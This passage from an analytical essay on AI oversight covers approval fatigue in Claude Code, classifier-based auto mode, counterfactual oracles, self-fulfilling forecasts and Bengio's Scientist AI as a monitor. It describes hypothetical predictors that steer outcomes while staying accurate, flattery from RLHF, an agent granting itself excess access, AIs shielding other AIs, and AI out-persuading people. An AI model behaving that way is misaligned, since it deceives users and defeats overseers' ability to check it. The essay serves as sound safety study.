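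A system at levels 2 to 4 is an oracle, and one at levels 5 to 10 is an agent. Moving from level 4 to level 5 means that the system carries out the decision instead of the person, but the person still makes it. Moving from level 5 to level 6 can change much more, because the system then acts unless the person objects. If the person is asleep, a level 5 system does nothing, but a level 6 system goes ahead. The program that sends each email after a week unless its user objects is at level 6, and it reaches level 7 when its maker removes the wait.

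In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a second way to divide the work, by stage: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For example, a ship's computer might track nearby vessels, work out which are on a collision course, choose a turn, and steer. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a captain might leave tracking and analysis entirely to the computer but still choose every turn.

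### When the automation fails

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later asked how people's performance changes as machines take over more of the work. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), they call their answer the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. According to this effect, more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails.

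Their evidence was a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that the rankings were identical, and −1 means that they were reversed. In routine work, the average score was +0.51 across 16 experiments, so more automation usually went with better results. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34 across nine experiments. More automation also tended to reduce people's awareness of what the system was doing.

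The pattern was much stronger in six experiments where the machine went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. The score for routine work rose to +0.68, and the score after a breakdown fell to −0.90. One explanation is that people who choose their own actions have to keep track of the situation, while people who receive a recommendation can stop doing so. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers often leave the operator to handle abnormal conditions, the hardest part of the job, but take away the everyday practice.

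If this is right, an important threshold lies between analysis and recommendation, before the machine takes any action. An oracle could be on either side of it, since both are answers. If a model lists the strengths and weaknesses of 20 grant applications, the officer still has to compare them, but if it names the best one, it has already made the comparison and the officer may never do so.

But the evidence for the threshold is thin. The researchers looked for a factor that might explain their results after they had seen them, and apparently only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Most of the 18 used students. A breakdown is also easier to notice than a bad recommendation. Drivers know when their navigation system has gone dark, but they can't tell from the screen that a turn is wrong.

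Jamieson and Skraaning, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. A computer guided the operators through test procedures with varying amounts of automation. More automation did not make them worse at handling a failure, and on one measure it improved their awareness. They concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

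Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve in the plant had failed, while the computer giving the guidance had kept working. One would expect a working assistant to help people deal with a broken valve. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, and that the experiment, with eight crews in each condition, may have been too small to find a difference. They conceded that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied to each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion.

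The objection about the valve seems decisive here because the experiment did not include bad advice. But it doesn't strengthen the meta-analysis, and trained professionals may not lose track of their work as easily as students in a laboratory.

### Following bad advice

Aviation Today (2000) reported on a direct test of bad advice, in which student volunteers did cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. When the researchers had the computer prompt them to do something wrong, the students made the error about 65% of the time, even though the flight instruments in front of them contradicted the prompt.

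Programmers who work with AI agents now face this problem many times a day. By default, Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file change and every command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether they are checking, someone has to insert a request that they should refuse.

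Anthropic had a research vendor test this with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

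The company compared the testers with what it calls auto mode, in which a second program, a classifier, reviews each command instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed.

If either a tester or auto mode could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 it missed, probably because some dangerous commands look harmless.

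Anthropic sells the product that did best in its study, which is a reason for some caution about the results. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a programmer who could lose a database may read more carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm. The experiment is stronger evidence, and manual approval would have to improve greatly on 13.6% to look like a good safeguard.

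### When overruling the machine helps

A person who reviews advice can remove errors and can also add them. Suppose a model says whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and a doctor can overrule it. If the model is right with probability a, and the doctor overrules a share f of its right answers and a share c of its wrong ones, then together they are right with probability

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The doctor improves on the model only if (1 − a)c is greater than af.

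Suppose a model is right on 900 X-rays out of 1,000, and a doctor overrules half of its wrong answers and one in 20 of its right ones. The doctor fixes 50 errors and introduces 45, so together they get 905 right. If a better model is right on 990 and the doctor overrules it at the same rates, the doctor fixes five errors and introduces about 50. The total then falls from 990 to about 945, even though the doctor is no worse at reading X-rays.

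This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for some questions and badly wrong for others. Suppose ten commands out of 1,000 would destroy a company's data. A reviewer who stops half of the destructive commands and one in 20 of the harmless ones saves the data five times and causes about 50 needless interruptions. Most companies would gladly accept that. A person can therefore make a system less accurate but safer, as long as needless refusals do little harm and the person catches a fair share of the disasters, which the testers failed to do.

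### What a real decision needs

Anthropic's figures suggest that people check plans much more closely than single commands. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting a large job, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to run single commands. Many of the rejections may only reflect taste, since a programmer can reject a safe plan because of its style, but users who reject this many plans must be reading at least some of them. A plan comes up once, before the work begins, when it is still easy to change.

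Requests to run single commands come up dozens or hundreds of times a day. Spending two minutes on each of 200 requests would take six hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day. Spending ten seconds on each would take about half an hour, so most people will spend ten seconds or less. Asking for more approvals can therefore reduce deliberation, because each new request takes time and attention from the others.

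Extra time does little for a reviewer who has no information from outside the system under review. Programmers use the "push" command to copy their work to a shared store of code. A push can be routine if the store is private but leak company secrets if it is public, and a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which. Anthropic now has auto mode look up whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role that gave full control of the whole account. To catch this, a reviewer would have to know what the role allowed, and that information might not be in the request.

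Explanations from the system are a partial remedy. According to slides from NASA, transparency can ease the problems that come with more automation by helping people keep track of what is going on. But an explanation helps most when the reader can compare it with something else. If the model in the X-ray example has mixed up two patients, its explanation will be a clear description of the wrong patient's bones, so the doctor would do better to check the name on the film.

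The person also needs to be able to refuse without serious consequences. A junior accountant may have a week to examine a payment and every relevant document, yet still approve it because the finance director has already promised the money. Refusal is also harder when there is no alternative. A town council whose old water pipes are failing will probably accept a poor plan for the water supply if it is the only one, but could refuse it more easily if the council had asked for two.

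### Proofs and twenty-year plans

A reviewer with plenty of time, good information and the freedom to decide may still be unable to check an answer if checking it is as hard as finding it. But some answers are much easier to check than to produce. For example, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 and 97 do.

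Mathematical proofs can work the same way when software checks them, as Sarma and Hay proposed. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematics manuscripts that one of its models had written, many with proofs in Lean, a language that software can check. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, even if the search took enormous computing power and ideas that no reader would have had.

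A person has much less to check when a proof is written in Lean. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the one people care about, because a small mistake in a definition can turn a famous open problem into a trivial exercise. A mathematician can finish reading a page of definitions carefully, but has to read the whole argument when a manuscript has no Lean proof.

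Now suppose a ministry asks a model for a plan to reform the country's schools, whose effects will appear when today's five-year-olds look for work. Officials can check the plan's arithmetic and references. They can't check its forecast about employment in 20 years, however long they spend reading, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. At best, they can judge whether the plan sounds right, and a model that writes well will produce plans that sound right whether or not they are. This can happen even when the model is honest. How far a skilful writer could exploit it is a separate problem.

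The ministry could first try the reform in 30 schools, or adopt one part that it can reverse, and see what happens within a year. This would let officials check part of the model's answer, though not effects that take longer than a year to appear. To approve the trial, they would need to judge only whether it would do much harm if the model were wrong, which they are far better placed to judge than whether the model is right about the next 20 years.

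How much a person's approval reduces risk therefore depends heavily on what the person is approving. It reduces risk a great deal for a theorem with a formal proof, although software does nearly all of the checking. For the school reform, it may add little beyond a second opinion from somebody who has read only the model's side.

### Will competition remove the person?

All of this assumes that organisations keep a person in the process. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that they will be under constant pressure not to. The economic part of the argument goes roughly like this:

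1. A process can't go faster than its slowest step allows.
2. As machines improve, the person who reviews their work becomes the slowest step.
3. The gain from removing that person therefore grows as the machines get better.
4. Firms and armies that remove the person will beat those that don't.

The first step is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a person takes up a share h of the original time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

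1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. Suppose an agent takes an hour to write a program and a person takes half an hour to review it, so h is one third. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the job takes 36 minutes instead of 90, which is only 2.5 times faster. However fast the agent gets, the job can never be more than three times faster than it was, because the half-hour review remains.

Gwern's examples come from fields where speed or volume matters a lot. A firm that trades shares in microseconds can't wait for people to approve each trade, so when its software goes wrong, it may lose a fortune before anyone understands the problem. The US Air Force has struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern cites signs that heavy workloads were leading the pilots to approve decisions without properly checking them. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers,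 human players once improved the results considerably by choosing among the machines' suggestions. From about 2007, the humans increasingly decided games by making mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, and so became a source of error like the doctor with the better model.

The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose its own experiments, look things up and decide how long to think will learn more than one that must rely on what people give it. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to answer. The proof holds for ability, provided that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. It has no bearing on safety. A car without a speed limiter can also do everything that a car with one can, but it can be driven at more dangerous speeds.

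Recent practice with coding agents largely supports the economic argument. Anthropic complained in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that frequent approvals stop users from starting a large task and walking away. Many users had already found ways to avoid them. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

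In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It reported that users of auto mode on business plans submit about 25% more finished pieces of code, though the people who adopted it first may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic also found that the share of projects showing signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

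People are still involved, though. At Adobe, a team has agents build and test web pages in auto mode, and engineers review the finished work. Nuro, another Anthropic customer, runs research agents overnight and has people review the results in the morning. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocked commands in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to personally review important changes to live systems.

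Competition seems to be moving the person's decision to the beginning and end of a job rather than removing it. This can be an improvement, because people do look at plans, but it also means that each decision covers more. An engineer who arrives in the morning to a night's worth of code has to judge all of it at once, and it is too late to stop anything irreversible the agent did.

Programming is also an unusually easy place to give up step-by-step approval. Programmers can test code before they use it and restore an earlier version if it fails, and machines do much of the checking. Speed is a weaker reason to remove people where delay does less harm. A funder that takes an extra month over its grants, for example, will rarely lose them to a faster funder. It is tempted instead to save on salaries, which it can do while keeping a person in the process, by giving one officer the work of ten.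 Gwern allows that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change. A law that requires a signature can keep a person in the process for decades without ensuring that they read what they sign.

Replacing a tired reviewer with a good classifier may well reduce the risk from accidental errors, and on Anthropic's figures it does. But when many users rely on the same classifier, a bad command that it misses can get through in thousands of sessions and harm many of them at once. Most of a thousand inattentive reviewers would miss that command too, but if each had a 13.6% chance of catching it, about 136 would notice, and only one would need to report it.

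## Does it matter whether answers are chosen for their effects?

Output bandwidth, causal path and human deliberation all describe what can happen after a system produces an output. A rival view holds that the danger depends mostly on how the system selected that output. An honest surveyor and a contractor who wants the repair work could both tell a council that its bridge is unsafe, using the same number of bits and leaving the council equally free to ignore them. But the contractor's mistakes will tend to lead to more repair work, whereas the surveyor's won't favour anyone in particular.

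The rival view is strong because choosing answers for their effects is what separates an adversarial system from one that makes accidental errors. But nobody can tell from an output alone whether it was chosen for its effects, so builders who accept this view try to train systems that aren't rewarded for the effects of their answers.

Rewarding accuracy isn't enough, because some answers are self-fulfilling, meaning that people's responses make them true or more nearly true. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence and the company fails. The system earns its reward for accuracy, even if the company would have survived without the prediction.

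### Rewarding only unread answers

Besides the low-bandwidth oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works like this:

1. A user asks about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle outputs a number, o.
3. With a small probability, a random device triggers an "erasure event", E.
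4. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then does the user read o.
5. If E happens, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle according to how close o was.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)².

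The oracle's expected reward is the probability of E multiplied by its expected score when E happens. It can't change the probability of E, so it can only try to improve the score. With the squared-error rule, the expected score is

E[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (o − E(F | E))²

Var(F | E) is the variance of F when nobody reads the answer, a measure of how uncertain F is. An unread answer can't affect the share price, so o doesn't influence this variance or the expected price, E(F | E). The best the oracle can do is make the last term zero by answering o = E(F | E). It would gain no extra reward from a message that persuades the user to release it, because the reward is 0 if the user reads the message, and an unread message can't persuade anyone.

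The oracle must not be able to predict whether the erasure will happen. If it could predict that the user would read an answer, every answer would score 0, so it would have no incentive to give an accurate one.

This design does not limit the length of an answer. A user can ask many questions under one erasure event and add up the scores, or ask which of several outcomes is most likely. Suppose three candidates have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of winning an election, and the oracle names one candidate and gives a probability o that the candidate will win. It scores 2o − o² if that candidate wins and −o² otherwise. For any candidate, its expected score is highest when it reports the true probability p, which gives p². That is 0.25 for the favourite, 0.09 for the runner-up and 0.04 for the outsider, so it names the favourite.

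### What it cannot answer

The automatic system has to score the answer without anybody reading it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after the answer is erased. A 50-page funding plan is even harder to score. To find out how good an unread plan is, a machine would have to carry it out, which would make the oracle an agent.

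Relying on erasures also slows learning, because the oracle gets feedback only on erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased, it needs 50,000 questions to get feedback on 500 answers. A higher rate would teach it faster but leave more users without an answer. Those users must not ask a second oracle instead, because the first could predict that they would. Its answer would then describe what happens if people read the second oracle's prediction, when the user wanted to know what would happen if nobody read either oracle's prediction.

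Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids losing answers by having erasures happen only in the oracle's model of the world. The oracle computes the best answer for an imagined world in which people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real one. Because real users never see a blank screen, the oracle has no direct evidence of what they would do if they did. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received answers to other questions, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. The oracle's accuracy then depends on how well those occasions substitute for a blank screen.

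The counterfactual oracle is most useful for warnings. A city could ask how many homes a river will flood next month and put up barriers if the number is high. Fewer homes would then flood than the oracle forecast, as the city hoped. The oracle is much less useful to a central bank that wants to know what prices will do after it publishes the forecast, because the oracle predicts what would happen if no one saw the forecast.

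### A company that reads its forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody reads a prediction, the profits range from 0 to 25. If people do read it, the company makes 70% of what it would have made, plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company that would have made 6, the profit is therefore

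0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o = 4.2 + 0.6o

The oracle learned to predict a profit of 6, which is correct if nobody reads the prediction. If people read it, the company makes 7.8. During training, the network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. By the same formula, a published prediction is too low by 30% of the company's original profit, so even a perfect counterfactual oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19 on published predictions across the 26 companies.

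A prediction that is still right after publication has to satisfy o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives 4.2/0.4 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would choose this number, and the company would make 4.5 more than if the oracle had published nothing. So 6 and 10.5 are both accurate, but only 10.5 depends on what readers will do.

The coefficient 0.6 measures how strongly an answer acts, since raising the prediction by 1 raises the profit by 0.6. We can call this coefficient k and see what happens when it changes.

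| k | Profit if the oracle publishes 6 | Prediction that is right after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 42 |
| 1 | 10.2 | None |

When k is 0, the profit doesn't depend on the number predicted, though publishing any prediction still costs the company 30% of its profit. At 0.3 the two effects cancel out, so 6 is right whether or not people read it. At 0.9 the company makes 42, and nearly all of this comes from the prediction. At 1, the profit is always 4.2 more than the prediction, so no prediction can be right. Since k depends on the readers and not on the oracle, the same oracle could report what would have happened anyway in one market and cause most of the outcome in another.

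A system can arrive at a self-fulfilling answer without planning to. Suppose k is 0.6 and a simple program always predicts that profit will be the same as last year, with a first prediction of 6. The profits will be 7.8, then 8.88, then about 9.53, approaching 10.5. The gap to 10.5 shrinks by 40% each year, even though the program has no information about whether anyone reads its predictions.

### Drawing the incentive

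Everitt and colleagues find such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which have nodes for the system's decision, its reward and other relevant facts, and arrows from causes to effects. To see whether the system could gain by controlling some fact, one deletes the arrows that bring it useless information and looks for a path of arrows from that fact to the reward. The system can gain only if there is such a path, and even then it depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out.

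In one of their examples, a program uses a step counter to recommend how many calories a person should eat, and its reward is the person's fitness. Exercise affects fitness, so the program would gain from controlling how much the person exercises. Another program estimates walking distance from the same steps, but controlling that estimate wouldn't help the first program because the estimate adds no information to the step count.

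In the diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another runs from the state of the world to the reward. The first arrow gives the system the ability to influence the world, and the second gives it an incentive to do so. A counterfactual oracle never has both at once. When people read its answer, the reward is always 0, so nothing in the world affects the reward. When a machine scores the answer, nobody reads it, so the answer can't affect the world.

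This analysis depends on the diagram being accurate. Everitt and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, and few people would have thought to include an arrow for that effect. The diagram also shows what would earn the system a reward, but a trained network may have learned to pursue something else.

### Scores that reward influence

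In the company example, the prediction fully determined the profit. When the outcome stays uncertain, scoring a published forecast for accuracy can do more damage. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 30% plus half of whatever chance a forecaster announces. The self-consistent forecast is 60%, because 30% plus half of 60% is 60%. With a squared-error penalty, the average penalty for this forecast is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the forecaster announces 100% instead, the bank fails 80% of the time and the average penalty is 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. The forecaster therefore gets a lower penalty for a less accurate forecast that makes the bank more likely to fail.

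If p is the announced chance and q the resulting one, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² penalises inaccuracy. But q(1 − q) shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain, so the forecaster also gains by making the world easier to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the same concern about an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions.

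Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* that when an event has two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence on it is bounded, a suitable scoring rule can bring the forecast with the highest expected score as close as one likes to a self-consistent one. They proved that this is impossible for more than two outcomes.

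The bank shows how such a rule can work. Proper scoring rules can take the form g(p) + (q − p)g′(p), where g is a convex function, meaning that it curves upwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best forecast:

p − q = q′ × g′(p)/g″(p)

q′ is how much the real chance rises per unit increase in the announced chance. For the bank, it is 0.5. If g(p) = e^(50p), then g′/g″ is 1/50, and the best forecast is off by only 0.5/50, or one percentage point. The forecaster announces a 62% chance of failure, and the real chance is 61%.

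This rule has a serious practical drawback because it penalizes the same small error about 2 × 10^17 times as heavily near 90% as near 10%, so a system that learned from these scores would learn almost nothing about unlikely events. Even a self-consistent forecast can do harm, since announcing 60% doubles the bank's chance of failing compared with announcing 0%. A good scoring rule removes most of the reward for distorting a forecast, but people still react to what is announced.

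### An AI with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, hopes to build Scientist AI, an AI that has no preferences about the effects of its answers. In the original plan, a world model generates causal theories and weighs them by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a given question is correct.

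The plan relies on the idea, from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, that a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another. By that test, even a classifier has a goal if its builders artificially give one class twice the weight of another. Scientist AI is supposed to have no room for preferences, because the data and starting assumptions determine a single correct probability for each question, and a fully trained system would report that probability.

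By the paper's own account, this doesn't quite work. Real networks only approximate the correct probability. Also, when an answer affects what it predicts, several answers may each be right if the system gives them, so the system would in effect choose which one comes true. One proposed remedy is to ask about a world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence, much as with the counterfactual oracle.

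*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing an answer from predicting its effects. A trained network, the Predictor, estimates what would happen if the system published each possible answer. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for an answer that would still be right after publication. For the company, the Predictor would estimate that publishing 6 leads to a profit of 7.8 and publishing 10.5 leads to a profit of 10.5, so the scaffold would pick 10.5. If several answers pass, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. People still have to decide which self-fulfilling answer is best, but they can do so openly and in advance.

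Training must also be "consequence-invariant", which roughly means that it never favours a version of the Predictor because of the effects its answers would have. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever chance the Predictor announces between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is perfectly accurate. A Predictor with the goal of moving the counter to +10 could announce 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Starting from 0, the counter would reach +10 in 20 steps on average, with no loss of accuracy.

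Since left and right are interchangeable in this example, a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat them as mirror images. If it announces 70% at position −3, it has to announce 30% at +3, and it has to announce 50% at 0. This rules out steering towards +10 but, as the paper acknowledges, not towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries there are, and the real world has far fewer obvious ones than a counter on a line.

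The 2026 design also changes the training data. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data records that the website made this claim, not that the Earth is flat. This is meant to make the Predictor treat goals and lies in human writing as facts about the people who wrote it, instead of imitating those goals and lies. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain why some current systems break safety rules to protect other AIs.

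### A number that blocks an action

In the invited talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio proposed using such systems as monitors that reject dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted agents. Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the probability that the patch will cause some specified harm, and a short program blocks the patch if that probability is too high, without anyone having to read the estimate.

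On the three measures of degree, this guardrail resembles the model that operates the dam's valve, because its decision is a single bit that takes effect at once without human deliberation. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their Predictor can be an agent even if the Predictor is not. They would defend it by pointing to how training selected the number. If a company instead trained its guardrail on customer satisfaction, the guardrail would learn to allow whatever customers wanted to install.

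A good guardrail should also account for uncertainty. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and the patch is harmless under one and disastrous under the other. A system that settled on the harmless theory would allow the patch. Scientist AI is supposed to average over both theories, which gives a 50% chance of disaster and a clear reason to block the patch.

Much depends on how the threshold works. The 2026 paper compares the chance of harm from answering with the chance of harm from staying silent, using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of harm. An answer that raises the chance from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. A threshold of 0.5 would block the first answer and allow the second, although each adds one percentage point. It would also block an answer that raised the chance from one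 in a million to two in a million.

A guardrail that applies a risk threshold to each action doesn't limit the total risk, because small risks add up over many patches. When the guardrail blocks a patch, nobody finds out whether the patch would have been harmful. A company could learn this only by trying some blocked patches on isolated computers, just as a hospital has to test a treatment before anyone can score the counterfactual oracle's answer about it. *AI Safety* presents Scientist AI as a complement to independent verification and operational controls, which seems the right role for it.

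### Objections and replies

Critics of the original proposal argued that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by adding a loop or relabelling its outputs. The 2026 paper accordingly limits its claims to harm from hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It excludes misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. The remaining objections concern whether the Predictor could acquire such goals anyway.

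One concern is that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, so changing the world can't improve its training score. They allow later versions to learn from the consequences of earlier answers. That kind of learning made the simple program drift from 6 to 10.5, but their Predictor is supposed to treat a forecast's publication as one cause of the outcome. From a record that somebody published 6 and the company made 7.8, it can learn how much a published forecast changes what the company makes, instead of concluding that the company would make 7.8 without one.

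Another objection is that goal-seeking could appear by accident. Nobody would have rewarded it, but training might still produce a network that pursues some aim of its own. The reply is a theorem:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training error, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training made them at most 1,000 times as common, the probability that training produces a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

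These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured C or R for a real network. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. But the errors could share a cause, as with the swimming pool's checks. A single false belief, such as that a certain chemical is harmless, could produce all of them. C is also hard to bound. If the machinery for planning helps a network predict what people will do, training will favour that machinery because it improves accuracy, even if training never rewards an effect on the world.

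The problem of eliciting latent knowledge also arises, because a network may contain information that it doesn't report. The design makes the Predictor support its answers with explicit statements and penalises it when the probabilities of those statements are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network could encode beliefs that it can't put into words.

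The 2026 result is therefore conditional. It gives the requirements for a safe Predictor but includes no finished method for preparing the data and no trained system to test. The plan is to train the Predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model, so tests of today's chatbots provide little evidence about whether it would work.

### Degrees of selection

Selection for effects can itself be a matter of degree. Suppose the company forecaster loses the squared error of its published prediction but also receives a bonus of w for each unit of profit, perhaps because the company's owners pay it. With k at 0.6, its best prediction is

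o = 10.5 + 1.875w

With no bonus, it predicts 10.5. If w is 0.8, it predicts 12 and the company makes 11.4. If w is 1.6, it predicts 13.5 and the company makes 12.3. The distortion grows smoothly with the bonus.

The size of the bonus (w) and the strength of the answer (k) are different quantities. A biased forecaster can have a large w but a k near zero because nobody believes it, and a famous forecaster can have a large k even if it is honest and has no bonus. Biased selection causes harm only when there is both a bonus and an answer that influences events, so limiting what an output can affect is still useful when nobody knows how the system selects its answers.

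Most current chatbots are somewhere in the middle. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly and so selects them for one effect, a rater's approval. Flattery is a predictable result, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that it can harm vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs. But a chatbot that flatters its user to get a good rating is much less worrying than one that chooses its words for their effects over the next year.

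### What an outsider can check

An outsider can't detect selection for effects by checking only whether the answers are right. In the example of the counter, a Predictor that steers towards +10 and one that always announces 50% are both perfectly accurate. An auditor could tell them apart by comparing their forecasts at mirror-image positions, but only because the auditor already knows that left and right should be interchangeable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their training requirement is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour.

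Another test is to change how people will respond and see whether the answer changes. A counterfactual oracle should predict 6 for the company whatever the value of k. But if k rises from 0.6 to 0.9, an honest forecaster whose predictions are published has to change its answer from 10.5 to 42, because the correct prediction has changed. So the test works for a counterfactual oracle, but it can't show whether a forecaster that is supposed to take its readers into account is choosing answers for their effects.

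Training records are more informative because they can show whether a system was rewarded for ratings, sales or anything else that happened after people read its answers. An auditor also has to look at how the developer decided which version to release. Suppose a developer trains ten forecasters on fixed data and then sells the one whose published forecasts came true most often. Training didn't reward any of the ten for influencing readers, but the developer may have picked the one that influenced them most. The training code wouldn't show this selection, so the auditor would need the developer's records of the other nine and its reasons for rejecting them.

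## How far can answers alone move the person who decides?

If the auditor misses a forecaster chosen for its influence, the remaining protection is that the person reading the forecast can ignore it. That protection is weak if well-chosen text can lead people to decisions they would otherwise reject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much text can persuade people, using nearly 19,000 written conversations with 6,923 participants.

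### Debaters and canvassers

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100. They then typically spent about 14 minutes in a written conversation with a person or an AI model that argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

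| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | Extra points AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. No individual's estimated effect was reliably above the AI average.

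Approving or refusing a request is a yes-or-no decision, so the number of people who change sides matters more than the average shift in opinion. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of those who switched would probably have done so anyway, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice.

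In the last experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

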